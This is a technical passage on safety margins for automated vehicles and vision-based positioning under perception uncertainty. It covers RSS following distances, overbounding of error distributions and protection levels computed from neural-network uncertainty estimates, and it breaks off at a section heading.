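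Whether an undetected shortfall of a few metres causes a crash depends on how b_r is defined. With the first two errors combined, the system reports a gap of 35 m and a front car at 20 m/s, which satisfies the rule. If the gap is really 34 m and the front car is doing 19 m/s, the rear car is 2.6 m too close. In the formula's worst case, braking at exactly 4 m/s², it hits the stopped car at about 16 km/h. Braking at 4.2 m/s² would avoid the collision. Hasuo defines b_r as the hardest comfortable braking, so the car can still brake harder in an emergency. Koopman and colleagues define it as the least braking the car can count on, which leaves no guaranteed reserve. A developer who relies on hard braking to make up for perception errors therefore needs to know that it will be available, for example on a wet road.

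On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph (16 km/h), injuring nobody. The bus had pulled out from a stop and then halted. According to Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, the car had detected the front section of the bus before the rear section blocked its view. The software accounted for the bus bending in the middle, and it kept reacting to the predicted movement of the hidden front section even though the rear section was in plain view and had stopped. As a result, the car braked too late. Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars and told the US road safety regulator that the fault was wrong predictions of how articulated vehicles move. The car had detected the bus, but a distance rule using its predicted position would have overestimated the gap.

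### Keeping every credible world safe

Czarnecki and his colleagues proposed an extension called perceptual-uncertainty-aware RSS (PURSS), which judges a misperception by its effect on the set of safe actions. An error is dangerous if it makes an unsafe action look safe. Mistaking a standing pedestrian for one walking at 0.1 m/s does not matter if the same actions are safe in both cases.

PURSS replaces the single estimate of the scene with a set of estimates that are all credible at a chosen confidence level. A speed becomes an interval, a class such as "car" becomes a broader class such as "vehicle", and a yes-or-no property can become "either". The car may take an action only if it is safe under the RSS rules for every estimate in the set.

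A car sets its following distance by assuming the worst case within its measurement error. If it measures the gap to within 1 m and the front car's speed to within 1 m/s, it has to assume that the gap is 1 m shorter than reported and the front car 1 m/s slower. At 20 m/s, it must therefore keep a reported gap of 37.6 m instead of 34.1 m, about 10% more. Uncertainty about what an object is adds far more distance. If the software cannot rule out that a vehicle ahead is parked, it can no longer subtract the front car's braking distance, and the required gap rises to 59.1 m.

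Czarnecki uses this structure to set different requirements for different questions. In his example, the car must determine whether something obstructs its lane, and the distance to it within 5 cm, with an error probability of 10⁻⁹, 100% of the time it operates. Distinguishing a moving vehicle from a stationary object requires an error probability of only 10⁻⁴, with distance to within 25 cm and speed to within 0.5 m/s, 90% of the time. Those tolerances would add about 1.5 m to the gap at 20 m/s. In the remaining 10% of the time, the car would have to allow for both possibilities and be ready to stop.

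The first of these requirements is extremely strict for a neural network. In the same talk, given around 2019, Czarnecki concluded that developers could not assure machine learning with the certainty that collision avoidance requires. He thought it was useful for anticipating risks further ahead. Groß, Adler and colleagues also point out that the PURSS proposal did not examine whether its assumptions are feasible or how much the approach reduces performance (*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, 2022).

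Assuming the worst value in every interval at once can be more cautious than necessary. In the example above, the gap error adds 1 m and the speed error 2.4 m, a total of 3.4 m. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, they are unlikely to both be at their worst at once, and a margin of 2.6 m would give the same probability of failure as each interval has alone. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) therefore puts the limit on the final distance rather than on each input. It caps the probability that the car would need a larger envelope, given full knowledge, than the one it applies. The smaller margin depends on knowing how the errors are related, and a common cause such as fog can make them all large together.

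No version of this approach handles an object that the detector missed. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) divides perception uncertainty into uncertainty about an object's state, class and existence. Intervals cover uncertainty about state and broader classes cover uncertainty about class, but a missed pedestrian has no entry in the object list to widen.

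### When the worst case is too long

Perception errors of 1 m or 1 m/s change the required gap by a few metres. The table of hidden distances shows that the braking values matter more, and Koopman and colleagues argue that nobody knows these values well. A car's braking depends on the grip between its tyres and the road, which varies with ice, water, temperature and tread. The brakes can also fade from overheating or get wet in a puddle. A downhill slope uses up part of the available braking, and so does a bend, because the tyres must also steer. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², which increases the required gap in the worked example from 34 m to 48 m.

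The front car, by contrast, may brake harder than assumed. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some may exceed this with better tyres or brakes. The two cars may also be on different surfaces. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the car behind is slightly to the side, on ice.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for a range of braking abilities with both cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration of up to 0.3 g. These are some of the results:

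| Front car's braking | Own braking 0.05–0.1 g | Own braking 0.3–0.4 g | Own braking 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 664 m | 68 m | 9 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |
| Above 1 g | 727 m | 132 m | 72 m |

The distances in the table run from 1.4 m to 727 m. The bottom row sets no upper limit on the front car's braking, and its figures match those for a front car that stops instantly. Moving from the top row to the bottom adds only about 64 m, while moving from good grip to ice under the following car's wheels adds more than 650 m. A single rule for every condition would have to use the largest figure everywhere, and other drivers would not accept a gap of several hundred metres on a dry summer day. In some situations, no distance is enough. In Koopman and colleagues' extreme example, the front car slides down an icy valley, up the far side and back down into the car following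 it.

The paper rejects two obvious ways to handle perception error. Using probability distributions in the formula would give up much of the benefit of a proof. Choosing a "worst case" that is only usually the worst would hide the problem without solving it.

The paper proposes dividing the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the vehicle may drive, into many small regions. One of these micro-ODDs might cover dry, flat, divided highways at 54–56 mph, and another might cover icy hills. Braking values have firm limits within each region, so engineers can prove that a following distance is safe there and physically test the worst case. The uncertainty is then about which region the car is in, which it estimates from sensor readings, maps, weather data and prior expectations. For example, it would switch to an icy micro-ODD before crossing a bridge in near-freezing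 weather, even if it had seen no ice.

A separate region of operating conditions is worth creating only if it allows a much shorter gap in a common situation and the car can detect when it applies. To estimate its grip, the car might have to test its brakes occasionally. Developers could start with slow, cautious driving in most conditions and add faster regions as they validate them. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of choosing between regions for later work. The remaining risk lies in that choice, because a safety proof that assumes a dry road doesn't hold if the car fails to detect ice.

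### Agreeing on what is reasonable

Another reply is to specify which worst cases a car must allow for. Hasuo gives the example of a comet striking the car in front and stopping it dead. RSS excludes such events because nobody would hold the following car responsible. The same reasoning excludes another driver's reckless cut-in. RSS therefore guarantees that a car will not cause a collision, but the car could still be in one it didn't cause.

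IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, applies this reasoning to safety models in general, not only RSS. It sets out the minimum assumptions a model must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake and how quickly it may move sideways, but leaves the numerical values to developers and regulators. Jack Weast of Intel, a co-author of Koopman's paper, chaired the group that wrote the standard.

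The standard makes the assumptions explicit, so a regulator can compare them between companies, but it cannot ensure that they are correct. If a developer assumes 8 m/s² and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the following distance in the worked example is 5 m too short, even if the assumption was reasonable. Agreeing on assumptions about other drivers also does little to address the largest numbers in Koopman and colleagues' table, which come from the car's own loss of grip, a foreseeable hazard on winter ice.

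### Choosing a pessimistic value while driving

A car can also estimate an uncertain quantity as it drives and allow for the error in the estimate. Groß and colleagues, from the Fraunhofer institute for software engineering and Bosch, tried this with the friction between the front car's tyres and the road. Friction limits that car's braking to a maximum deceleration of μ × 9.8 m/s², where μ is the friction coefficient. Underestimating μ is dangerous because the front car may then stop sooner than expected. The usual solution is to assume the highest plausible value, which Groß and colleagues set at 1.1.

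The simplest design, the uncertainty supervisor, receives one friction estimate and the probability that the true value is higher. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the software discards the estimate and uses a friction value of 1.1. This wastes information, because it ignores even estimates that narrowly fail the test. The safety margin selector instead receives a full probability distribution for friction. It picks the lowest value that the true friction will exceed with no more than the accepted probability.

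Suppose the model estimates a friction of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the accepted probability that the true friction exceeds the assumed value is one in a million. On a bell curve, this puts the assumed value 4.75 standard deviations above the estimate, at 0.895. The car then assumes the vehicle ahead can brake at 8.8 m/s² instead of 10.8 m/s², which shortens the required gap at 20 m/s by a little over 4 m. If the estimate is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same calculation gives 1.375, which is above the worst case of 1.1. The selector then uses 1.1, so the estimate does not shorten the gap.

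Groß and colleagues simulated lorries following each other at 60–80 km/h through a year's mix of dry, wet, snowy and icy days:

| Method | Average gap, 0.1 s response | Average gap, 0.8 s response |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume worst-case friction | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor, fixed threshold | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Safety margin selector, fixed threshold | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Safety margin selector, adaptive threshold | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

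The best method cut the gap by 29% with the short response time and by 13% with the longer one. Both reductions were 4.3 m, because the friction estimate affects only the front car's braking distance. The adaptive threshold allowed a probability of 10⁻⁵ when a driver was supervising and 10⁻⁶ otherwise, but it shortened the gap by only another 0.3 m. It also carries a risk, described in ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, that developers who divide driving into ever finer situations can make each one look rare enough to need less protection.

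Groß and colleagues assumed in the simulation that friction errors follow a bell curve whose width the car knows. The figures therefore show how much road a trustworthy distribution would save, but not whether a neural network can supply one, which the section on bounds from an error distribution discusses. The threshold also applies to each estimate separately. If the software made ten independent estimates a second, a probability of one in a million would allow one failure in about 28 hours of driving on average. A failure would cause harm only if the front car braked close to its limit at that moment, but errors that persist from one estimate to the next would lengthen the dangerous period. The paper leaves this dependence over time as an open problem.

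### Room inside the lane

A car can leave a larger gap to the car ahead when perception is poor, but it cannot widen its lane. Designers therefore set the lane envelope by calculating the largest error the car can tolerate in the available space. Reid and colleagues derived their limits this way from US road standards, including the freeway limit of 1.40 m along the road given earlier.

One way to set lane margins is to draw a box around the car's estimated position, large enough to contain the real car whatever the error. If the whole box fits between the lines, the car must be in its lane. On a straight US freeway, the lane is 3.6 m wide and the largest passenger vehicle is 2.1 m wide, which leaves 1.5 m, or 0.75 m on each side.

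On a bend, a long box takes up more width, because its outer corners swing towards the outer line while its inner side comes closest to the inner line at the middle. For a lane of width w and radius r, Pythagoras' theorem gives the widest box of length y that fits:

x = √((r + w/2)² − (y/2)²) + w/2 − r

The permitted sideways error is half the difference between x and the car's width, and the permitted error along the road is half the difference between y and the car's length. Allowing more error in one direction leaves less for the other.

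For freeways and their interchanges, Reid and colleagues allowed an error of 1.5 m along the road, small enough to find an exit ramp reliably. Adding that margin to both ends of the largest passenger vehicle, which is 5.8 m long, gives a box 8.8 m long. On a bend with a radius of 150 m, the box can be 3.54 m wide, which leaves 0.72 m on each side of the vehicle, only 3 cm less than on a straight road. On local streets they required the same accuracy along the road and sideways, because a right-angled turn swaps the two directions. A 3.0 m lane with a 20 m radius then allows an error of 0.33 m in each direction, compared with 0.45 m sideways on a straight street of the same width.

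Part of this allowance goes to errors in heading. If the car's estimated heading is wrong, its front and rear corners are not where the software places them. As a rule of thumb, the heading error in radians multiplied by the length of the car comes off the sideways limit. At 1.5° on a freeway, that is 0.15 m, which reduces 0.72 m to 0.57 m. On local streets Reid and colleagues allow only 0.5°, which leaves 0.29 m. The sideways limits for position error alone are larger for narrower vehicles:

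| Vehicle | Freeway | Local street |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-size car | 0.72 m | 0.44 m |
| Full-size car | 0.66 m | 0.38 m |
| Standard pickup | 0.62 m | 0.34 m |
| Largest passenger vehicle | 0.57 m | 0.29 m |
| Six-wheel pickup | 0.40 m | Not set |

By comparison, Reid and colleagues list an alert limit of 2.5 m for telling parallel railway tracks apart.

Reid and colleagues derived how rarely the error may exceed these limits from a safety goal, not from the geometry. The goal was to make driving 100 times safer, about as safe per mile as US airline travel, which allows two fatal crashes in 10 billion miles. They assumed that one failure in 100 leads to a fatal crash, divided the resulting allowance of failures between the vehicle and its driving software, and gave positioning a tenth of the software's share. This allows one positioning failure in a billion miles, which they converted to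 one in 100 million hours. Each step involves a judgement, and they consider the ratio of failures to fatal crashes reliable only to within a factor of ten.

"Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles" also gives accuracy targets for everyday performance, which are about a third of its error limits. Lateral error should stay within 0.20 m on freeways and 0.10 m on local streets 95% of the time. The one-third ratio assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, so a system whose errors have heavier tails could meet the 0.20 m target and still miss the safety goal.

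Some residential lanes are only 2.7 m wide, but Reid and colleagues left these out of their derivation as exceptions. On such a lane with a 20 m curve radius, their formula would leave the largest passenger vehicle about 0.19 m on each side before any heading error. The limits also allot all the spare width to estimation error. A car that steers 0.2 m off the centre of a freeway lane, for example to keep away from a lorry, has 0.37 m left instead of 0.57 m. If the car locates the lane lines from a map instead of detecting them with its sensors, map errors use up some of the same space.

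Delay between position updates adds to the error along the road. At 130 km/h, a vehicle that updates its position ten times a second travels 3.6 m between updates, more than twice the permitted error. Reid and colleagues ask for 200 updates a second, which reduces the distance to 0.18 m. Satellite receivers and lidar typically provide 10 to 20 a second, so an inertial sensor has to track the vehicle's position between their updates.

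In 2019 they judged that no single technology could meet these requirements in all weather, road and traffic conditions. Ford's research cars met many of them by combining lidar, radar, cameras, satellite positioning and inertial sensors, but the sensors' cost was an obstacle to production.

Fixed limits also require the same accuracy on a wide, straight road as on the tightest bend of the same road type. Reid and colleagues suggest that a detailed map could store the lane geometry, so that the car would need to locate itself more precisely only where space is short. *Integrity for autonomous vehicles and towards a novel alert limit determination method* argues that aviation's rules for satellite positioning do not apply directly to cars. It aims for a limit that keeps the vehicle safe while using as much of the space between the vehicle and the lane edge as possible.

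## Bounds from an error distribution

The friction margin that Groß and colleagues simulated requires knowing how the car's errors are distributed. Aviation has a standard method for this problem, which came from satellite navigation. Engineers collect measurement errors and choose a simple distribution whose tails are at least as heavy as the observed ones. They then work out how the errors combine into a position error and multiply its standard deviation by a factor that depends on the allowed integrity risk.

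### From measurement errors to a position bound

The factor, usually written K, comes from the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. For an integrity risk IR split equally between errors in the two directions,

K = Φ⁻¹(1 − IR/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. A risk of 1 in 10 million gives K = 5.33, a value that aviation standards use. The risk also needs a time span. Aviation allows 2 failures in 10 million approaches of 150 seconds, and Trilles, Maliet and colleagues, in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*, point out that K must take account of how long errors persist. If one approach contained ten independent errors, each could fail only 2 times in 100 million, and K would rise to 5.61.

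A satellite receiver measures its range, or distance, to each satellite and solves for its position. Its position error in any one direction is then a weighted sum of the range errors, with weights s₁, s₂ and so on that depend on where the satellites are. If the range errors are independent and have standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the position error has the standard deviation

σ_pos = √(s₁²σ₁² + s₂²σ₂² + …)

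and the protection level is K × σ_pos.

Suppose a train uses five satellites, and the weights for its position along the track are 0.8, −0.6, 0.5, −0.9 and 0.2. If every range error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, σ_pos is 1.45 m and the protection level is 7.7 m. That would be within the 10 m that Europe's Rail wants in stations.

Real range errors do not follow a bell curve closely, least of all in the tails. Checking each range at the probability that matters, by making sure its error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations no more than once in 10 million times, does not guarantee that the position bound holds. Suppose each range error in the example is always either +5 m or −5 m, with equal chance. No error exceeds 5.33 m, so every range passes the check. But the weighted errors can add up to 15 m, and 10 of the 32 combinations of signs exceed the 7.7 m bound, so the position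 bound would fail 31% of the time. Trilles and colleagues describe a less artificial case with seven GPS satellites above Toulouse, in which every range error is within its own limit but the height error is larger than its bound.

### Overbounding

Bruce DeCleene solved this problem for aviation in 2000 by comparing the two curves at every error size instead of at one. F_X(x) is the cumulative distribution of the real error X, the probability that the error is x or less. A simpler distribution O overbounds X if

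F_X(x) ≤ F_O(x) for all x ≤ 0, and F_X(x) ≥ F_O(x) for all x ≥ 0.

In other words, O has at least as much probability as X beyond every point on either side of zero. The ±5 m error fails this condition because half of its probability lies beyond +1 m, compared with only 16% of the bell curve's.

The condition is useful because it survives addition. If O overbounds Y, and X is another independent error, then X + O overbounds X + Y, provided that all the distributions are symmetric about zero and have a single peak there. The proof rests on one formula, in which f_X is the probability density of X:

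F_{X+O}(z) − F_{X+Y}(z) = ∫₀^∞ [F_Y(x) − F_O(x)] × [f_X(z + x) − f_X(z − x)] dx

The first bracket is never negative, by the definition of overbounding. When z is negative, z + x is closer to zero than z − x, so the density of X is higher at z + x and the second bracket is not negative either. The sum that contains O therefore has at least as much probability below z, and the same argument works in reverse for positive z. Engineers can replace the errors one at a time until they all follow bell curves, which can be added exactly. Z. W. Birnbaum published the underlying mathematics in 1948.

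The mixture that Walter and colleagues used, in which 1 error in 30 comes from a bell curve twice as wide as the one for the rest, shows how much an overbound can widen the protection level. Measured in metres, the mixture's overall standard deviation is 1.05 m. A bell curve with this standard deviation gives the train a protection level of 8.1 m, which the true error would exceed about once in 100,000 times, or 100 times more often than allowed. To overbound the mixture out to errors of about 10 m, which occur once in 50 million measurements, the bell curve needs a standard deviation of about 1.8 m. This raises the protection level by almost 6 m to 13.9 m, which is too wide for the station.

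The 10 m cut-off is necessary because a bell curve's tail falls so steeply that any heavier tail eventually crosses it. Engineers justify such a cut-off with core-tail overbounding. The bell curve covers all but a small leftover probability, and engineers assume that any error in the leftover is infinitely large. The leftovers of all the error sources add up, and the total must stay below the integrity risk. If the total were half of a risk of 1 in 10 million, K would rise only from 5.33 to 5.45. Showing that the leftovers are small enough is much harder, since with 20 error sources each leftover would need to be well below 5 in a billion. Trilles and colleagues report that engineers rarely show this and often assume that the overbound holds to infinity.

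The method also assumes that the errors are independent, but delays in the atmosphere or reflections from a building can affect several ranges at once. If all five errors in the example were perfectly correlated in the worst way, the bound with 1 m errors would be 16 m instead of 7.7 m. Overbounding works on one direction at a time, which suits a train on its track or a car's separate limits along and across the road. According to Trilles and colleagues, nobody has yet developed a general theory for errors in several dimensions.

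### Biased and lopsided errors

Measurement errors usually have some bias, and nothing guarantees that their distribution is symmetric or has a single peak. Paired overbounding drops all of these assumptions and keeps only independence. It uses two curves, a left one L and a right one R, such that

F_R(x) ≤ F_X(x) ≤ F_L(x) for every x.

Engineers normally choose two bell curves with the same standard deviation, one shifted by −μ and the other by +μ. The protection level is then K × σ_pos plus the sum of the shifts, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A shift of 0.2 m on each of the five ranges would add 0.6 m to the train's bound.

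The weakness of this version is that the left curve must cover the real error on both sides, with a heavier tail than the real error on the left and a lighter one on the right. A wide bell curve can meet both requirements only if it is shifted far to the left. One remedy, called excess mass, lets the total probability of each curve slightly exceed 1, which relaxes the requirement on the side that doesn't matter. Another, two-step overbounding, first fits a pair of symmetric, single-peaked curves of any shape and then overbounds each with a bell curve. This second method is less wasteful, but it needs an optimization program, and an outsider who receives only the final parameters cannot easily check them.

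*Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* (Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler test. It keeps DeCleene's original condition, drops the requirements that errors be symmetric and single-peaked, and multiplies the protection level by an inflation factor. For example, an error that is zero half of the time and otherwise follows the right half of a bell curve would satisfy the condition, but its average would be 0.4 of the curve's standard deviations. Twenty such errors would add up to 8 standard deviations on average, whereas the usual calculation assumes that they cancel. The inflation factor covers the worst such combination. It grows with the number of error sources and appears to shrink as the allowed risk gets smaller. Sources known to be symmetric and single-peaked can count together as one.

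The group compared the methods on five days of GPS and Galileo measurements from a ground station in France. The errors had a median bias of 0.23 for GPS and 0.16 for Galileo, in units of the standard deviation that aviation's error model predicts. Paired overbounding needed shifts of 4.9 and 1.6, respectively, even with excess mass, and the two-step method needed 1.6 and 0.2. The wide-sense method used the median biases but usually needed a larger standard deviation. All three methods gave very similar bounds on height, with the wide-sense bounds slightly smaller. Because the comparison treats the distribution observed over those five days as the true one, it shows how much each method widens the bound but does not show whether the bound would hold in service.

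### What a known shape is worth

All of these methods rely on knowing something about the shape of the tail. Suppose that engineers know only the mean and the variance of an error. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, then gives the best possible bound:

P(error exceeds its mean by k standard deviations or more) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

For a probability of 1 in 10,000, k is √9,999, or about 100, whereas a bell curve needs only 3.7. Some distributions do reach 100. For example, with a standard deviation of 1 m, the error could be −1 cm in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and +100 m in the other. A perception system that nearly always measures precisely but sometimes locks on to the wrong object has errors of roughly this kind.

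Heavy-tailed models lie between the two extremes. A common one is Student's t-distribution, a bell-like curve whose degrees-of-freedom parameter sets how heavy the tails are. The table shows how many standard deviations a one-sided bound needs under each assumption.

| Allowed probability | Bell curve | Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | Mean and variance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |
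| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.2 | 30 | 3,162 |

For a car whose sideways position error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the middle row gives margins of 0.37 m, 0.75 m and 10 m. A mid-size car on a US freeway has 0.72 m to spare, so it could drive with the bell curve's margin but not with the Student's t-distribution's, which is 0.03 m too wide. The third margin is wider than two lanes.

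Heavier-tailed curves are also harder to work with, because a sum of Student's t errors generally isn't another Student's t error, and software has to compute its tail numerically. When the errors follow bell curves, their weighted sum does too, so a receiver needs only their standard deviations.

### A network that estimates its position error

In satellite positioning, engineers can derive how range errors turn into position errors. No such formula links a camera image to a car's position error, which depends on buildings, lighting and the image features a neural network has learned to use. Gupta and Gao (2021), in *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, trained a network to estimate the position error directly, along with its uncertainty. They describe their approach as the first to use data-driven methods to compute protection levels from several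 sources of error.

The method starts with a position estimate from any source, a camera image taken at that moment and a 3D lidar map of the area. The software works out which points of the map a camera at the estimated position would see and projects them into a depth image. The depth image and the camera image line up if the estimate is right, and otherwise the mismatch indicates how far the car is from the estimated position. An existing network, CMRNet, turns the mismatch into a position and rotation error. A second network with a similar design, CovarianceNet, estimates the standard deviation of the position error in each of three directions and the correlations between those errors.

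Gupta and Gao trained the two networks in turn. For the uncertainty, they used a loss based on the normal distribution. It penalizes an error more when the stated uncertainty is small, and it also penalizes large uncertainty, so the network can't lower its loss by always reporting a wide spread. The network learns to estimate how noisy its outputs are on inputs like its training data, but this estimate doesn't show when the network is wrong for other reasons.

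To look for such mistakes, the software repeats the calculation from 24 made-up positions, chosen at random within 1 m and 5° of the estimate. The offset of each one from the estimate is known, so the software can subtract it from the network's answer. For example, if the estimate is 0.5 m too far left and a made-up position is another 0.8 m to the left, the network should report an error of 1.3 m, and subtracting 0.8 m should give 0.5 m. If the 24 answers differ widely after this subtraction, the network is unreliable there or the surroundings are ambiguous, as with a wall that has many identical windows.

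The software then gives less weight to answers far from the median and combines all 24 into one distribution for each direction. Each answer contributes a bell curve centred on its estimated error, with the width from CovarianceNet plus an allowance for rotation error. The result is a Gaussian mixture, which can have several peaks and heavier tails than a single bell curve. Finally, the software finds the points that leave half of the allowed risk in each tail, and takes the larger of their distances from zero as the protection level.

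Gupta and Gao trained the networks on 11,455 images from KITTI drives around Karlsruhe and tested them on a separate drive with 4,441 images. They created the position estimates by moving the true position by up to 2 m and turning it by up to 10°. The allowed risk was 1%, and the limits were 0.85 m sideways and 1.50 m along the road.

| Bound built from | Bound broken, in each direction | Average excess over the error, sideways | Average excess, along the road | False alarm rate, sideways | False alarm rate, along the road |
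|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CovarianceNet alone | 5% | 0.42 m | 0.64 m | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| With 24 positions, equal weights | 1% | 0.51 m | 0.82 m | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| With 24 positions, outliers weighted down | 1% | 0.49 m | 0.77 m | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The network's own uncertainty estimates were too small, since their bounds failed five times as often as they should have. If the errors followed a bell curve, the standard deviations would be about 24% too small. The 24 positions corrected the failure rate but added 0.07 m of margin sideways and 0.13 m along the road. The false alarm rate is a weighted share of the alarms that went off while the true error was within the limit. With these false alarms, the system would often have stopped the car needlessly.

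The 1% target is very loose, since at ten images a second it allows one broken bound every ten seconds on average. When Gupta and Gao set a lower target, either the failure rate didn't fall as it should or the bounds and false alarms grew sharply. They suspect that their distribution doesn't represent the uncertainty accurately below 1%. The test was also favourable because they built the map from lidar scans recorded on the same drive as the images, so parked cars, trees and building works had no time to change. All 24 answers use the same camera image, so glare or a misleading view could shift them all in the same direction without increasing their spread.

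### Runway corners and consistency checks

More recently, aviation researchers have worked on using a camera to guide landings when satellite signals fail. A network finds the corners of the runway in the image, and software uses the corners' known locations to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. Unlike Gupta and Gao's direct approach, this one has a formula that links measurements to position, so engineers can reuse most of the satellite method.

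Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks on about 10,000 runway images to report each runway corner's position and its standard deviation. The best network located the corners to within half a pixel on average. The one they examined further had an average error of 0.8 pixels and typically reported standard deviations of about 1 pixel. It was slightly overconfident, and the group suggests increasing each standard deviation by about 20%. This correction matters a great deal in the tail. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 times the reported one, a bound at 5.33 reported standard deviations is only 4.44 true standard deviations from the estimate. If the errors are normally distributed, about 9 in a million fall beyond that point, 90 times the intended 1 in 10 million.

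The group added a check from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Four corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the two spare measurements let the software test whether the corners are consistent with each other. It calculates the best-fitting position, works out where the corners should appear, and compares the differences between the predicted and detected corners with the reported standard deviations. In one case the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position fitted the resulting shape, so the differences were large. When the group shifted the points by 184 m in all its validation images, the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones.

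The check can only detect errors that make the corners inconsistent with each other. If all the corners move a few pixels in the same direction, they fit an aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction, so the differences stay small. Valentin and colleagues note that detection gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and becomes impossible when the correlation is perfect.

In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) calculate how wrong the position could be after the check has passed. One part of their bound is the usual multiple of the standard deviation, which covers ordinary noise. The other part covers a fault that the check might miss, such as a corner in the wrong place. For faults in a single corner, the software finds the direction that moves the position most relative to the visible disagreement it causes.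 It then assumes the largest fault in that direction that could plausibly go unnoticed.

In the paper's example, the allowed risk is 1 in 100,000, split equally between noise and faults. The noise half gives a multiplier of 4.56. The paper assumes that each corner is faulty in 1 image in 10,000, so about 4 images in 10,000 contain a fault. To stay within the fault half of the risk, the check may miss at most 1.25% of these faulty images. It may also raise a false alarm in at most 1 good image in 100,000. With two spare measurements, the bound must therefore allow for a fault that produces a disagreement of about 7 standard deviations.

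For a simulated runway 3 km long, with corner errors of 1 pixel, the bound along the approach path was more than 700 m at a distance of 2 km. The sideways and height bounds were 24 to 52 m at the distances tested. A single camera looking straight at the runway measures forward distance poorly because moving closer and tilting the camera change the image in almost the same way. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the bounds at 2 km fell to under 140 m along the path, 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height. Going from four landmarks to 30 along the runway's edges also reduced the bound along the path at 1 km, from over 400 m to under 26 m.

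The same geometry would affect a train that used one camera to judge its distance to a signal or platform, although a track map would remove several of the unknowns. The bounds are also proportional to the pixel error, so a network with half the error halves them, provided its stated precision is right.

The simulation contained no neural network and drew its noise from the same bell curve that the calculation assumes. The fault rate of 1 in 10,000 is also an assumption, since nobody has measured one for these networks the way satellite operators have for satellites. If it were 1 in 1,000, two corners would be faulty together in about 6 images in a million, which alone would use up more than half of the allowed risk. With only four corners, the method cannot cover two faults at once. It also assumes that corners fail independently, but the 184 m error moved the whole far end of the runway,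 including two corners. Bruvik and colleagues say that operational use would require a bound on the real fault rate, which they plan to estimate from the network's failures.

### When the tail is heavier than the model

Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, measured the shape of a network's errors more directly. They took existing networks that find points such as knees and ankles on people in photographs, and trained an added part to predict the uncertainty of each point. They then compared stated coverage with actual coverage on COCO, a standard set of everyday images. For one of the larger networks, the two differed by 6 percentage points on average with a bell curve, even after they had adjusted the uncertainties on held-out data, and by 0.2 points with Student's t-distribution.

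Part of the reason is how developers train these networks. The usual training loss for such points levels off as the error grows, so training does little to correct the largest errors. Some of these occur when the network confuses a person's left and right legs, which produces an error as large as the gap between them. Errors also tend to be smaller on the training images than in use, so uncertainty estimates learned from them can be too small.

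Klushyn and colleagues, most of whom work at Airbus, then applied the method to runways. A bell curve fitted the image errors well there, probably because runways vary much less in appearance than people do. The landing system's later stages are also designed for bell curves, so the group didn't use a heavier-tailed model. The uncertainty of the calculated position was less accurate than that of the image points, because the calculation treats the geometry as linear and the camera's own measurements as exact. In fog at Charlotte airport, which differed from the training data, the network failed in several frames, and its estimated uncertainty didn't consistently grow. A protection level computed from that uncertainty could have stayed small while the position was wrong.

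Even in familiar conditions, the available tests don't reach the far tail of the error distribution. Klushyn and colleagues describe checking coverage at levels from 1% to 99%. The validation set of Valentin and colleagues contains 1,261 images, or about 10,000 corner coordinates, many of them related. Gupta and Gao plotted 15,000 bounds, enough to confirm a failure rate of 1% but not one of 1 in 10 million. A modest sample may fit both the bell curve and the Student's t-distribution in the earlier table, because they need almost the same margin at a probability of 1 in 100, but at 1 in 10 million their margins differ by a factor of six.

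Because checking such rare errors directly would take unrealistic amounts of data, Trilles and colleagues suggest extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that can extrapolate the tail of the error distribution from the largest errors observed. This would require a neural network's rare errors to follow the same pattern as the large errors already in the sample. Errors from causes missing from the sample, such as a foggy approach or a misread runway end, might not follow that pattern.

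## Worst-case bounds without probabilities

Engineers use overbounding and extreme value theory to describe how often large errors occur. They can instead assume only that an error never exceeds a stated maximum, work out every true state possible within that limit, and build an envelope around all of them. The envelope is then guaranteed to contain the true state, whatever the shape of the error distribution, but the guarantee is lost if an error exceeds the maximum. Researchers have applied this approach to the outlines of objects in camera images and to a vehicle's own position.

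### Enlarging a box until it covers the object

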